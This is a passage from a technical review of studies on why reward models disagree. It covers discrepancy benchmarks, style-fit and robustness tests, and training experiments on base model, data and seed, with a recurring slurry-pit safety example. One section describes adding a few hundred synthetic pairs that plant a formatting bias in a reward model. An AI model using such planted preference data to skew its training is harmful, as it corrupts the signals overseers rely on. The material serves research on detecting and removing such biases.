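| Second | +0.9 | +0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| Third | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |

If the method could keep only two pairs, it would keep the first and second, even though the models agree on the second and disagree on the third. Two margins with the same sign can differ by at most 1 on this scale, so only a discrepancy above 1 guarantees opposite preferences. In all five of the paper's published examples, the models have opposite preferences, with discrepancies between 0.60 and 0.83.

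The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, a general language model from Anthropic. Its instructions listed seven criteria: accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality. A reward model beat its opponent when it agreed with the judge and the opponent did not. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins to rank the reward models.

Two other language models and a panel of three language-technology researchers judged 200 of the selected pairs as a check. The language models agreed with each other on 94.5% to 96% of them, and Claude agreed with the panel's majority on 94.5%. This is reassuring for general questions, but none of the seven criteria covers danger to the person asking. Language-technology researchers might well miss that an answer about a slurry pit fails to warn about toxic gas.

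### How the ranking changed

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of the selected pairs that involved it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, even though it belongs to the family that leads RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well such models handle new and contentious cases.

The ranking barely changed once the team used at least five response pairs for each pairing of models, and it stayed similar across five runs with different prompts and answering models. Randomly chosen pairs often have one answer that every reward model prefers, and they gave much noisier rankings, which is a good argument for the method.

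The paper describes three kinds of failure. Some models preferred short answers where a longer explanation would have been better, some failed to recognize quality in literary or technical writing, and some applied the same standard to very different tasks. In one example, the task was to describe a scenario in which AI improves healthcare. One answer described a hospital's cardiology department, and the other followed a patient through five stages of primary care and closed with benefits and challenges. The judge and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B preferred the five-stage answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B strongly preferred the cardiology answer, scoring it 0.923 against 0.383 for the other, which the paper attributes to a bias against comprehensive technical content.

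One pair can't establish such a bias. Both answers use numbered steps, but they differ in topic, scope and specificity as well as length, and the reward model could have been responding to any of these differences. Such explanations can easily go wrong. In another example, the paper says QRM-Gemma-2-27B preferred one of two answers about an aggressive cat, but according to the scores it prints, 0.817 and 0.883, the model preferred the other. The examples are more relevant to the slurry pit than any single-word result because they show real reversals between complete and competent answers, but the explanations are best treated as hypotheses to test by rewriting the answers.

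After further training on 4,500 pairs that the method had selected and Claude had judged, an ArmoRM-style model's overall RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its safety score fell from 78.0% to 76.4%. The paper suggests that the training set was too small and covered too few domains.

### Why the selected pairs are not typical

The method picked items for their large discrepancies between reward models, so the last-placed model's agreement rate of 24.9% does not mean that it is wrong three times out of four overall. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the average agreement rate on such pairs would be 50% even if all ten models were excellent. The ten reported rates average 49.9%. A low rate shows that the judge usually sided with the other model when the two disagreed strongly, but it does not measure how often they disagreed.

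For each pairing of models, the method keeps ten response pairs out of 10,000. Two reward models could disagree on 0.1% of the pool or on 40% and supply ten reversals either way, so the final dataset can't be used to estimate how often they disagree on ordinary questions. That would take a random sample, or at least a count of reversals over the whole pool, which the paper does not report.

The rescaling also affects the selection. If a reward model gives one answer an extreme score, its other scores are squeezed into a narrow part of the range and its margins shrink. The largest discrepancies then occur mostly where the other model has large margins, so the test examines the other model's strongest preferences more than those of the first. Dividing each margin by the model's typical spread would reduce this problem.

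Researchers studying safety advice could still use the method to find cases for experts to read. From thousands of answers about confined spaces, they could select the few dozen on which reward models differ most. Experts could then identify the answers that would get someone killed, though the proportion of such answers would apply only to the selected cases.

### Choosing the answer that fits the request

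*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models change their preferences when the person asking wants something different. It has 1,097 items. For each original prompt, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A new prompt was then written for each answer, intended to make that answer the best of the four. For example, among the answers to a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse and formal one was given a prompt requesting a precise legal definition, and a chatty one was given a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

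Qwen3-235B, a large general language model prompted to rank the answers, did best of the 24 model configurations. It chose the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 49.16%. It scored 53.4% on safety prompts alone, and when it compared only two answers at a time, it was right in 73.2% of safety pairs.

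The safety part of RMGAP is closer to practical advice than most benchmarks, because Zhou and Li used harmless prompts and removed refusals. All four answers to a prompt are supposed to be acceptable, but the correct one is the one whose style fits the prompt. An item can therefore test whether a model recognizes a request for legal language without testing whether an answer would lead to harm. The farmer in the slurry-pit example doesn't say which style he wants, so a reward model must rely on its default preferences, whereas RMGAP was designed to measure how well a model departs from them.

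These accuracy figures only loosely limit how often two models could disagree. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is right in 73.2% of two-answer safety comparisons and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in 71.5%. If the second model makes all of the first one's mistakes plus a few more, they disagree on only 1.8% of pairs. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 55.3%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 40%. The real figure is probably below 40%, since the models share a developer and some pairs are hard for every model, but measuring it would require both models' verdicts on individual pairs.

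RMGAP measures disagreement within a model by giving each prompt two paraphrases and recording how often the model ranks the four answers in the same order for all three versions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so in 58% of cases overall and 57% on safety prompts. Qwen3-235B, which was just as accurate, did so in only 16%. If rewording a question changes a model's ranking this often, some disagreements between models would also appear or disappear with a different wording.

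Results also depend on the scoring method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller language model, got between 51% and 69% of safety comparisons right across four scoring methods. With the weakest method, which scores each answer separately, its accuracy over all domains was 43.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties are a likely reason, because the benchmark counts equal scores as errors.

Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and people checked a random 20% of the items. Real users may express their preferences less clearly, or may not know what kind of answer they need.

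### Small changes to the question or answer

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by making small changes to existing items and scoring them again. Five of the changes alter the question, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link at the end. The other five alter the answers by substituting synonyms, making them longer, structuring them with headings and lists, translating them, or both translating and structuring them.

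In the paper, confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the designated better answer wins. The method subtracts the new confidence from the old for each item, then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. An average drop of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10 would give an effect size of 0.4. To check whether chance could explain the result, the method randomly flips the signs of the drops many times and counts how often the resulting value is at least as large as the observed one.

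A reward model's confidence in an answer can fall without its preference reversing. If the margin drops from 3 to 1, confidence falls from 95% to 73% and the same answer still wins. If it drops from 0.2 to −0.2, confidence falls only from 55% to 45%, but the other answer now wins. A large effect size can therefore occur without any reversals, and many reversals can occur with a small effect size if the model started with near-ties.

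On general conversation, 20 of the 26 models lost significant confidence in the better answer when synonyms replaced key words. The structured layout had more mixed effects. Nine models lost significant confidence, with the largest effect size, 0.91, for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. Six became more confident, most of all Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.49.

This is close to the contrast between a framework and a checklist, but in the paper's formal set-up both answers in a pair can change, so a drop in confidence doesn't show that a model penalizes structure. The new layout could have helped the worse answer more, or made the two harder to tell apart. Measuring a preference for structure would require reformatting only one answer.

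Zang and colleagues report their safety results in a chart and a short description. The models were robust on mathematics and code, but much less so on conversation and on both safety subsets, one with prompts a model should answer and one with prompts it should refuse. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 did exceptionally well on code but had significant weaknesses on safety. Their explanation is that reward models are more easily distracted by surface features when the standard for a good answer is subjective.

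It isn't clear which side a slurry-pit question would fall on. Whether to refuse a borderline request involves a value judgement, but official guidance sets out the order of steps for entering a pit, which makes it nearly as objective as code. A reward model might be robust on such a question if it learned the procedure in pretraining, but might not be if it learned only what cautious advice usually sounds like.

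### The same models in different tests

Four reward models appear in all three studies that use full answers, so their results show how far the tests agree.

| Reward model | Agreement with the judge on selected pairs (Luo and colleagues) | Accuracy on two-answer safety comparisons (Zhou and Li) | Effect of a structured layout on confidence in conversation (Zang and colleagues; positive means a loss) |
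|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 73.2% | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 71.5% | −0.49 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 69.4% | −0.04 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 66.4% | +0.23 |

The first two columns rank the models quite differently. Of the six pairs of models, two are in the same order in both columns and four are in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33. Four models are too few for a firm estimate, but the model that was most accurate on RMGAP's safety prompts usually lost its strongest disagreements in the discrepancy competition.

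Both results can be right. RMGAP tells the reward model what kind of answer the user wants and tests whether the model favors that kind. The prompts in the discrepancy competition usually don't specify this, and Claude's preferences decide which answer is better. A model can be good at following a stated preference and still have defaults that differ from Claude's. An overall ranking of reward models is therefore weak evidence about which one would handle a slurry-pit question better.

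The way researchers write test items could matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Answers from different language models vary in many ways at once, so it helps to construct pairs that differ in only one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to study whether language models accurately summarize documents they disagree with. Each of its 940 pairs uses the same template twice and changes only the central claim. A reward-model test could likewise replace the gas test in a slurry-pit answer with advice to wear gloves and keep the rest of the answer the same.

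A drawback of templates is that every item shares the same style. The documents in that study all read like reports of large institutional research projects. If a reward model responds oddly to that style, this will affect every pair and can look like a general result. A reward-model study that relied on templated pairs would need to repeat the comparison on naturally written answers and report both results separately if they differed.

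### What released models can't show about causes

Released reward models usually differ in base model, data and training recipe at once, but two pairs come closer to differing in only one. The "love" and "freedom" models share a developer and preference data but have different base models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B share a developer and a Llama 3.1 base, but the second is from a newer generation and has a much larger training set. In the discrepancy competition, the two Skywork models ranked two poems for Women's Day in opposite orders. The older model scored the poems 0.288 and 0.096, and the newer one scored them 0.275 and 0.703.

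So a reversal can occur between models trained on the same data from different base models, or on different data within the same base family. These comparisons are imperfect, though, because the "love" model has 2 billion parameters and the "freedom" model 3 billion, and the newer Skywork model may differ from the older one in its training settings as well as its data. Each comparison also uses only one trained copy of each model, and a copy trained with another random seed might have ranked the answers differently.

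## Training experiments: base model, data and random seed

To find out why reward models disagree, several teams have trained their own, changing one factor at a time. The main factors are the base model, the preference data and the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. These experiments show what can reverse a ranking, but because none of them used domain-specific safety advice, they don't show how often the ranking of a framework and a checklist would reverse.

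### Tracing a preference back to the base model

Released reward models built on Llama favour words about individual achievement (agency), while those built on Gemma favour words about relationships (communion). Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference in the language models that such reward models are built on.

A language model gives every token a probability of coming next. The team put its 54 "best thing" and "worst thing" questions to a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, and ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them as the answer. On the "best thing" questions, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed on the "worst thing" questions. This held for the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, and for the versions that had only been pretrained,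 so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

The team's other method treats the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. When developers train a policy to earn a reward $r$ and penalize it for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms gives $\beta r(y) = \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ plus a constant. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, the formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama that way, but the calculation shows where the two models differ most.

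Used directly, the formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p),$$

with $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's. A word with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$ scores 0.48. A stray symbol with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log difference, 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero. As a check, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the weighted score put all ten at the top.

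For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The reward models' best-known disagreement therefore matches one of the largest differences between the language models they were built on.

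### How far more preference data shrinks the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, with identical data and settings. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 response pairs from a Skywork dataset, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four checkpoints (saved every 1,000 steps), and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. Changes in both models narrowed the gap. The Gemma model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama model's score for "families" rose and its score for "decision" fell.

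The source of the data made little difference to the final gap, but the amount did, and about 100,000 pairs or more appeared necessary to mitigate it. A third base model, Qwen, did not follow this pattern. Its preference for communion words was even stronger than Gemma's, the gap did not narrow at all during training on the Skywork data, and a gap with Llama remained after 106,000 pairs. Two released models from another team, built on Llama and Gemma and trained on more than 630,000 pairs, also still differed strikingly, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

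This partly resembles the two-feature example in the theory section, where training never changes a difference that the data do not test. Here the gap narrowed, so the preference data must have contained some information about agency and communion, but evidently not enough to remove the starting point's influence.

The figure of 100,000 pairs comes from one value contrast in one-word answers, with a single fixed seed, so it is not a general threshold. The team also used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA may preserve more of the base model's preferences than full training would, but the paper does not compare the two. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million pairs, about 260 times as many, so this gap may be smaller in them.

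### Crossing base models with datasets

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). They used the Tulu mix, which has about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled, and the Skywork mix, which has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. Three of the base models are successive stages of Tulu 3, whose developers trained it first to imitate good answers, then on preferences, and then by reinforcement learning.

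The table gives scores on two sections of the benchmark. The safety section again tests refusing and responding, and the factuality section tests whether a reward model can pick the one accurate answer among four.

| Base model (7 or 8 billion parameters) | Safety, Tulu data | Safety, Skywork data | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, imitation stage | 81.1 | 88.0 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
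| Tulu 3, preference stage | 81.3 | 90.4 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tulu 3, reinforcement stage | 81.8 | 89.3 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 78.4 | 83.6 | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.7 | 92.0 | 75.4 | 62.5 |

With every base model, the Skywork data raised the safety score by 5 to 9 points and lowered the factuality score by 8 to 13. A developer who chose a dataset by its safety score would therefore get a reward model worse at spotting factual errors. For a question about a slurry pit, factual accuracy probably matters more, because an assistant should clearly answer and a wrong oxygen limit can kill. Training on both datasets together gave the best average score with every base model.

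In some other areas, the base model mattered more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen scored 71.6 on mathematics after training on the Skywork data or on both datasets, higher than even the models with 70 billion parameters. Qwen is strong at mathematics, and the paper concludes that a reward model keeps such abilities of its base model.

The "base model" in these comparisons includes any training after pretraining. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the combined data from versions of Llama and Qwen with and without instruction tuning. On the Ties section, which rewards giving equally valid answers similar scores, Llama scored 54.1 without instruction tuning and 76.4 with it, while Qwen scored 71.1 and 87.6. Two developers who both report using "Llama 3.1 8B" could therefore start from different versions and end up with reward models that have quite different preferences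 between equally good answers.

The differences between rows of the table are less reliable than they look, because each row shows only the run with the highest average over all six sections for that combination. For Qwen on Tulu data, that run used two epochs and scored 78.4 on safety. A run with the same learning rate but one epoch had almost the same average (63.4 versus 63.7) and scored 88.0 on safety. Qwen beats the imitation-stage Tulu model on safety by 9.3 points at one epoch but loses by 2.7 at two. Comparing a single run per base model can therefore be misleading about which base scores higher on safety.

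### Preferring the writing of one's own base model

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text from the model they were built on. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had each reward model rank them. Because the answers differed in quality, a high rank alone would not show favouritism, so the team compared how different reward models ranked the same answers.

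Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than the other reward models did. The paper reports that this preference was slight but statistically significant. It persisted within each group of reward models trained on the same dataset. Reward models trained on the Tulu dataset, which contains answers by Tulu, also favoured Tulu's answers more.

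If a study compares frameworks written by a Llama model with checklists written by a Qwen model, a Llama-based reward model may score the frameworks higher because of their wording. Having each language model write both kinds of answer would separate the effect of wording from the effect of answer type.

### A few hundred pairs that reward formatting

A small part of the preference data can also determine how a model treats a specific feature. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started from 71,600 response pairs, all with a clear difference in rated quality, and added synthetic pairs that rewarded formatting. In roughly 500 of the training pairs (0.7%), the preferred answer was a bold copy of the rejected one. In roughly 1,000 others (1.4%), an answer formatted as a list was falsely labelled as the better one.

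A reward model trained in the standard way on this mixture preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Without the added pairs, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%, close to the neutral 50%.

The Bradley–Terry loss suggests why so few pairs are enough. Let $w$ be the amount that bold type adds to an answer's score. In an added bold pair the texts are identical, so the margin is just $w$, and every such pair pushes $w$ up. Ordinary pairs resist only if one answer has bold type and the other does not. Suppose that 5,000 do, that bold type occurs equally often in the better and the worse answer, and that quality alone gives the better answer a margin of 2. These pairs by themselves would keep $w$ at 0. The combined loss is

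$$500\log(1+e^{-w}) + 2500\log(1+e^{-(2+w)}) + 2500\log(1+e^{-(2-w)}),$$

which is smallest at $w \approx 0.38$. If the quality margin is 4 instead of 2, the best $w$ rises to about 1.14, because the loss on pairs that the model already ranks confidently hardly changes when $w$ increases. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner, as Li and colleagues did, probably weakens the resistance in this way.

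A bonus of 0.38 is modest, but it decides every comparison between answers that are otherwise equal. A win rate counts how often a format wins, not by how much, so 92.5% does not mean that the model strongly prefers lists. If a gas test gave a framework a 2-point lead over a checklist, a formatting bonus of 0.38 for the checklist would not change the order, but it would if the lead were smaller than 0.38.

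In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues added a misleading feature, the phrase "Yes, you are right.", to answers in 20%, 40% or 80% of a dataset whose paired answers also differed in quality. The phrase went to the preferred answer 70% of the time in some versions and 30% in others. If exactly one answer in each altered pair has the phrase, and its placement is otherwise unrelated to quality, the best-fitting bonus for the phrase is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in the first case and $-0.85$ in the second. Given enough data, the share of altered pairs should make little difference.

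The results roughly fit this. The team tested the models on pairs where the worse answer contained the phrase.

| Share of pairs altered | Accuracy when the phrase mostly marked the preferred answer | Accuracy when it mostly marked the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| 40% | 82.6% | 88.9% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 90.7% |

Reversing the association changed accuracy by 6 to 11 points, while quadrupling the number of altered pairs changed it by less than 4 points. Most answers kept their order because the quality difference was larger than the bonus.

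Scores on all four parts of a filtered RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points when the synthetic formatting pairs were removed. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that simple filtering harms a reward model's ability to judge quality. But a copy of an answer with bold added contains no information about quality, so it is unclear why removing such pairs would have this effect. The scores may have fallen because the better answers in RewardBench are more heavily formatted, or because the two training runs differed by chance.

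### Labels that apply different criteria

The added formatting pairs change one narrow preference, but labels collected under different criteria can change the ranking of most pairs in a test. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on a public Anthropic dataset that has one part labelled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They trained separate reward models on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part and both, using six small base models and three seeds for each combination of base model and training data.

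The helpful and harmless models preferred opposite answers on most safety questions. The table shows average accuracy on four RewardBench subsets and on instruction-following tests.

| Test | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming-sounding questions that a model should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Similar questions that it should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
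| Ordinary instructions (easy pairs) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Instructions with an attractive but wrong answer (hand-written pairs) | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

In the first row, the helpful and harmless models must have disagreed on at least 85% of pairs, since their accuracy differs by that much. They shared their base models, so the difference comes from the training data. However, the two parts of the dataset differ in their questions as well as in the criterion.

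Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the last row as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against superficially helpful answers. But the harmless models scored the worse answer higher in more than 80% of easy pairs (third row), so they may simply penalize answers that look helpful. In the last row the wrong answer is the one that looks helpful, so this penalty would produce good results even if the models were no better at interpreting the instruction. A model with this penalty might also rank a detailed, practical framework for entering a slurry pit below a vague warning, although the study did not test this.

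Models trained on both kinds of label took a middle position on the safety questions but matched the helpful models almost exactly on the other two rows. The paper also measures how much of the specialists' behaviour the mixed models kept. Of the pairs that at least one specialist ranked correctly, the mixed models ranked 62% correctly on safety tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. A low value does not necessarily mean that mixing destroyed an ability, because part of the shortfall follows from the definition. When two specialists nearly always disagree, one of them is right on almost every pair, so the measure is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. For example, on the alarming-sounding questions that a model should answer, the mixed models scored 68% on this measure, close to their ordinary accuracy of 64%.

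Even where the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero, which is consistent with the mathematical effect of pooling labels. Mixed training may therefore create more near-ties, which small influences can reverse.

To see where the conflict occurs, the study identified the 10% of neurons (individual units in the network) that were most active on each kind of data. The helpful and harmless models shared about half of the combined set, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about 1 point or less. Some of this difference may come from switching off more neurons, because an overlap of this size makes the shared group about twice as large as either specific group.

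The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from a helpful or a harmless model into the mixed model. They scored +1 when both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 when they changed it in different directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests the two kinds of training had given the same neurons conflicting roles. The average on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence there is weak.

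The base models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are far smaller than those used for leading reward models. All three kinds of reward model scored close to chance on several tests. A larger network might separate the two criteria more easily.

### Random seeds

A reward model has two kinds of seed. The fine-tuning seed affects the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the preference data. The pretraining seed affects the base model, so varying it means pretraining the language model again, which takes a lot of compute.

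In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores to answers from a policy that had moved away from that data. Combining several reward models helped, and it helped more when their pretraining seeds differed than when only their fine-tuning seeds did. This suggests that models from separate pretraining runs make more varied mistakes. Some errors remained because every model in the group made them.

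More recent experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the seed. Christian and colleagues kept the seed fixed, so their results cover one run per combination of base model and data. Tanwar and Atanasova used three seeds but mostly report averages across them. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. The average benchmark scores were 72.9 and 71.9 in one pair and 60.0 and 59.1 in the other. They do not say what differed within each pair, though they did vary the seed in their search.

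As with the accuracies on RMGAP, a difference of 1 point in average score is compatible with many more reversals. They should be concentrated among near-ties. Suppose that a response pair would have a margin of $\mu$ on average over many seeds, and that each run adds random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. With normally distributed variation, two runs then prefer opposite answers with probability

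$$2\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)\,\big(1 - \Phi(\mu/\sigma)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when $\mu = 0$, about 27% when $\mu = \sigma$, and about 4% when $\mu = 2\sigma$. Benchmarks that consist mostly of pairs with a clear winner will therefore show small seed effects even if the same seeds often reverse a framework and a checklist of similar quality.

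### Comparing the sizes

The studies use different measures, but most of the results imply a minimum rate of disagreement.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Measure | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Malik and colleagues) | Dataset | RewardBench 2 safety score | 3.5 to 4.7 points on average between two of the five bases, at most 10 |
| Tulu or Skywork data (Malik and colleagues) | Base model | RewardBench 2 safety score | 5 to 9 points |
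| One or two epochs, Qwen base (Malik and colleagues) | Base model, data and learning rate | RewardBench 2 safety score | 9.6 points |
| Possibly the seed (Malik and colleagues) | All listed settings | RewardBench 2 average score | About 1 point |
| Added formatting pairs (Li and colleagues) | The other training pairs | Win rate of bold type or lists | 40 points |
| Helpfulness or harmlessness labels (Tanwar and Atanasova) | Base model | Accuracy on alarming-sounding questions that a model should answer | 86 points |

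The first three rows can be compared, and none of base model, data or training length clearly has the largest effect. The seed figure is an average over six sections that hides opposite changes within them, so comparing it with a safety score understates the seed's effect. The last two rows come from tests designed to expose the feature that the researchers had changed. They show how large a reversal can be when the training data strongly emphasize one feature, and a mixed set of practical questions would show a smaller one. The agency and communion results don't fit in the table because they measure the ranks of single words.

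A direct test for safety advice would need to vary the base model, data and seed in the same experiment. A team could train 20 reward models, using five seeds for each combination of two base models and two datasets, and score the same frameworks and checklists with all of them. If models that differ only in their seed disagreed on 15% of pairs and models that also differ in their base model disagreed on 17%, changing the base model would have added little disagreement.

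## Rewriting experiments: how reward models score structured frameworks and general checklists

To find which parts of an answer gain or lose points, researchers change one feature and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Retraining the model can show where a preference comes from, but it can't show this. No published study appears to have run such a test on structured frameworks and general checklists. Several teams have tested layout, technical language, vagueness and length, which tend to differ between frameworks and checklists.

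### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures a reward model's preference for a feature, such as lists, by using a language model instructed to rewrite each answer, changing that feature and nothing else. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without lists is simpler, but it is misleading if the answers with lists are also better in other ways.

Language models don't follow that instruction perfectly. To show this, the team added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then measured how much the initial vowel affects the score from the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The true effect should be about zero. One review with errors in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the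 score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again. This third version, also free of errors, scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

RATE therefore leaves the original out of the comparison. With $y_1$ for the rewritten version that has the feature and $y_0$ for the rewritten version that lacks it,

$$\text{effect of the feature} = \text{average of } \big[r(y_1) - r(y_0)\big].$$

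If the original has the feature, $y_0$ is the first rewrite and $y_1$ is the second. If it doesn't, the order is reversed.

Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two conditions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and those changes must affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the feature. Both conditions are plausible for layout, because turning prose into a list, or a list into prose, requires no new information.

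The assumption that rewriting errors cancel out is much less plausible when comparing checklists with frameworks. To turn a checklist about gloves and boots into a framework, the rewriter has to add the gas test, the oxygen limit and the breathing apparatus. If it sometimes gets the limit wrong, the mistake appears only in the frameworks. Someone who knows the procedure would need to write or check these additions.

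The second rewrite matters in practice. On several leading reward models of the time, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing answers that also differ in other ways.

### Five features and four reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to study length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote every answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

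The four reward models were built on two sizes of Gemma and two sizes of Llama, and all were trained on the same Skywork data. Three people also compared the two answers in each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

On average, the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. They preferred the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, while people preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9%. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority least often for structure, at about 15%, and more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness.

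The low conflict on structure is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because people preferred the structured version about as often as the models did. If both chose it 89.5% of the time independently, they would conflict on only 18.8% of pairs, so a conflict rate of 15% gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2. The models and people both generally favour structure, but the models can't reliably identify the cases where people prefer prose.

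On jargon, if the models and people had chosen independently at the reported rates, the conflict would have been 48.5%, so the models did no better than chance. Overvaluing jargon doesn't fully explain this result, because for the conflict to exceed 50%, the models must have picked the plainer version in more than half of the cases where people preferred the technical one.

The human verdicts are also noisy. The published agreement rate for structure implies that all three raters agreed on only about 42% of the pairs with a majority verdict.

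These averages limit how much the four models could have disagreed. If the models chose the less structured version 10.5% of the time on average, two models disagreed on at most 21% of the structure pairs, averaged over the six possible pairings of models. The limit for jargon is about 65% by the same calculation. The paper doesn't report the actual disagreement rates, but these limits allow much more disagreement about jargon than about structure.

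Three LLM judges also preferred the flattering version, about 75–85% of the time. People preferred it about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. A reward model and an LLM judge could therefore disagree about an answer because of its tone, even if both assess its advice correctly.

### What the training data rewarded

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to see where these preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled as preferred 54.4% of the time. These imbalances arose without the deliberate contamination used in some training experiments.

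A 65.5% preference for structure in the labels can become an 89.5% preference in the models because even a modest bonus decides most comparisons between answers that are otherwise nearly equal, as with the added formatting pairs. If structure were unrelated to quality, the best-fitting bonus here would be $\log(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$. People also preferred structure more consistently in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, so the models' higher figure does not by itself show that they exaggerate the preference.

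The corresponding bonus for jargon is about 0.18. By the same reasoning, the technical version should have won most of the rewritten pairs, but the models scored it higher in fewer than half of them. Perhaps it lost points for being less clear, which would offset the bonus by a different amount in each pair.

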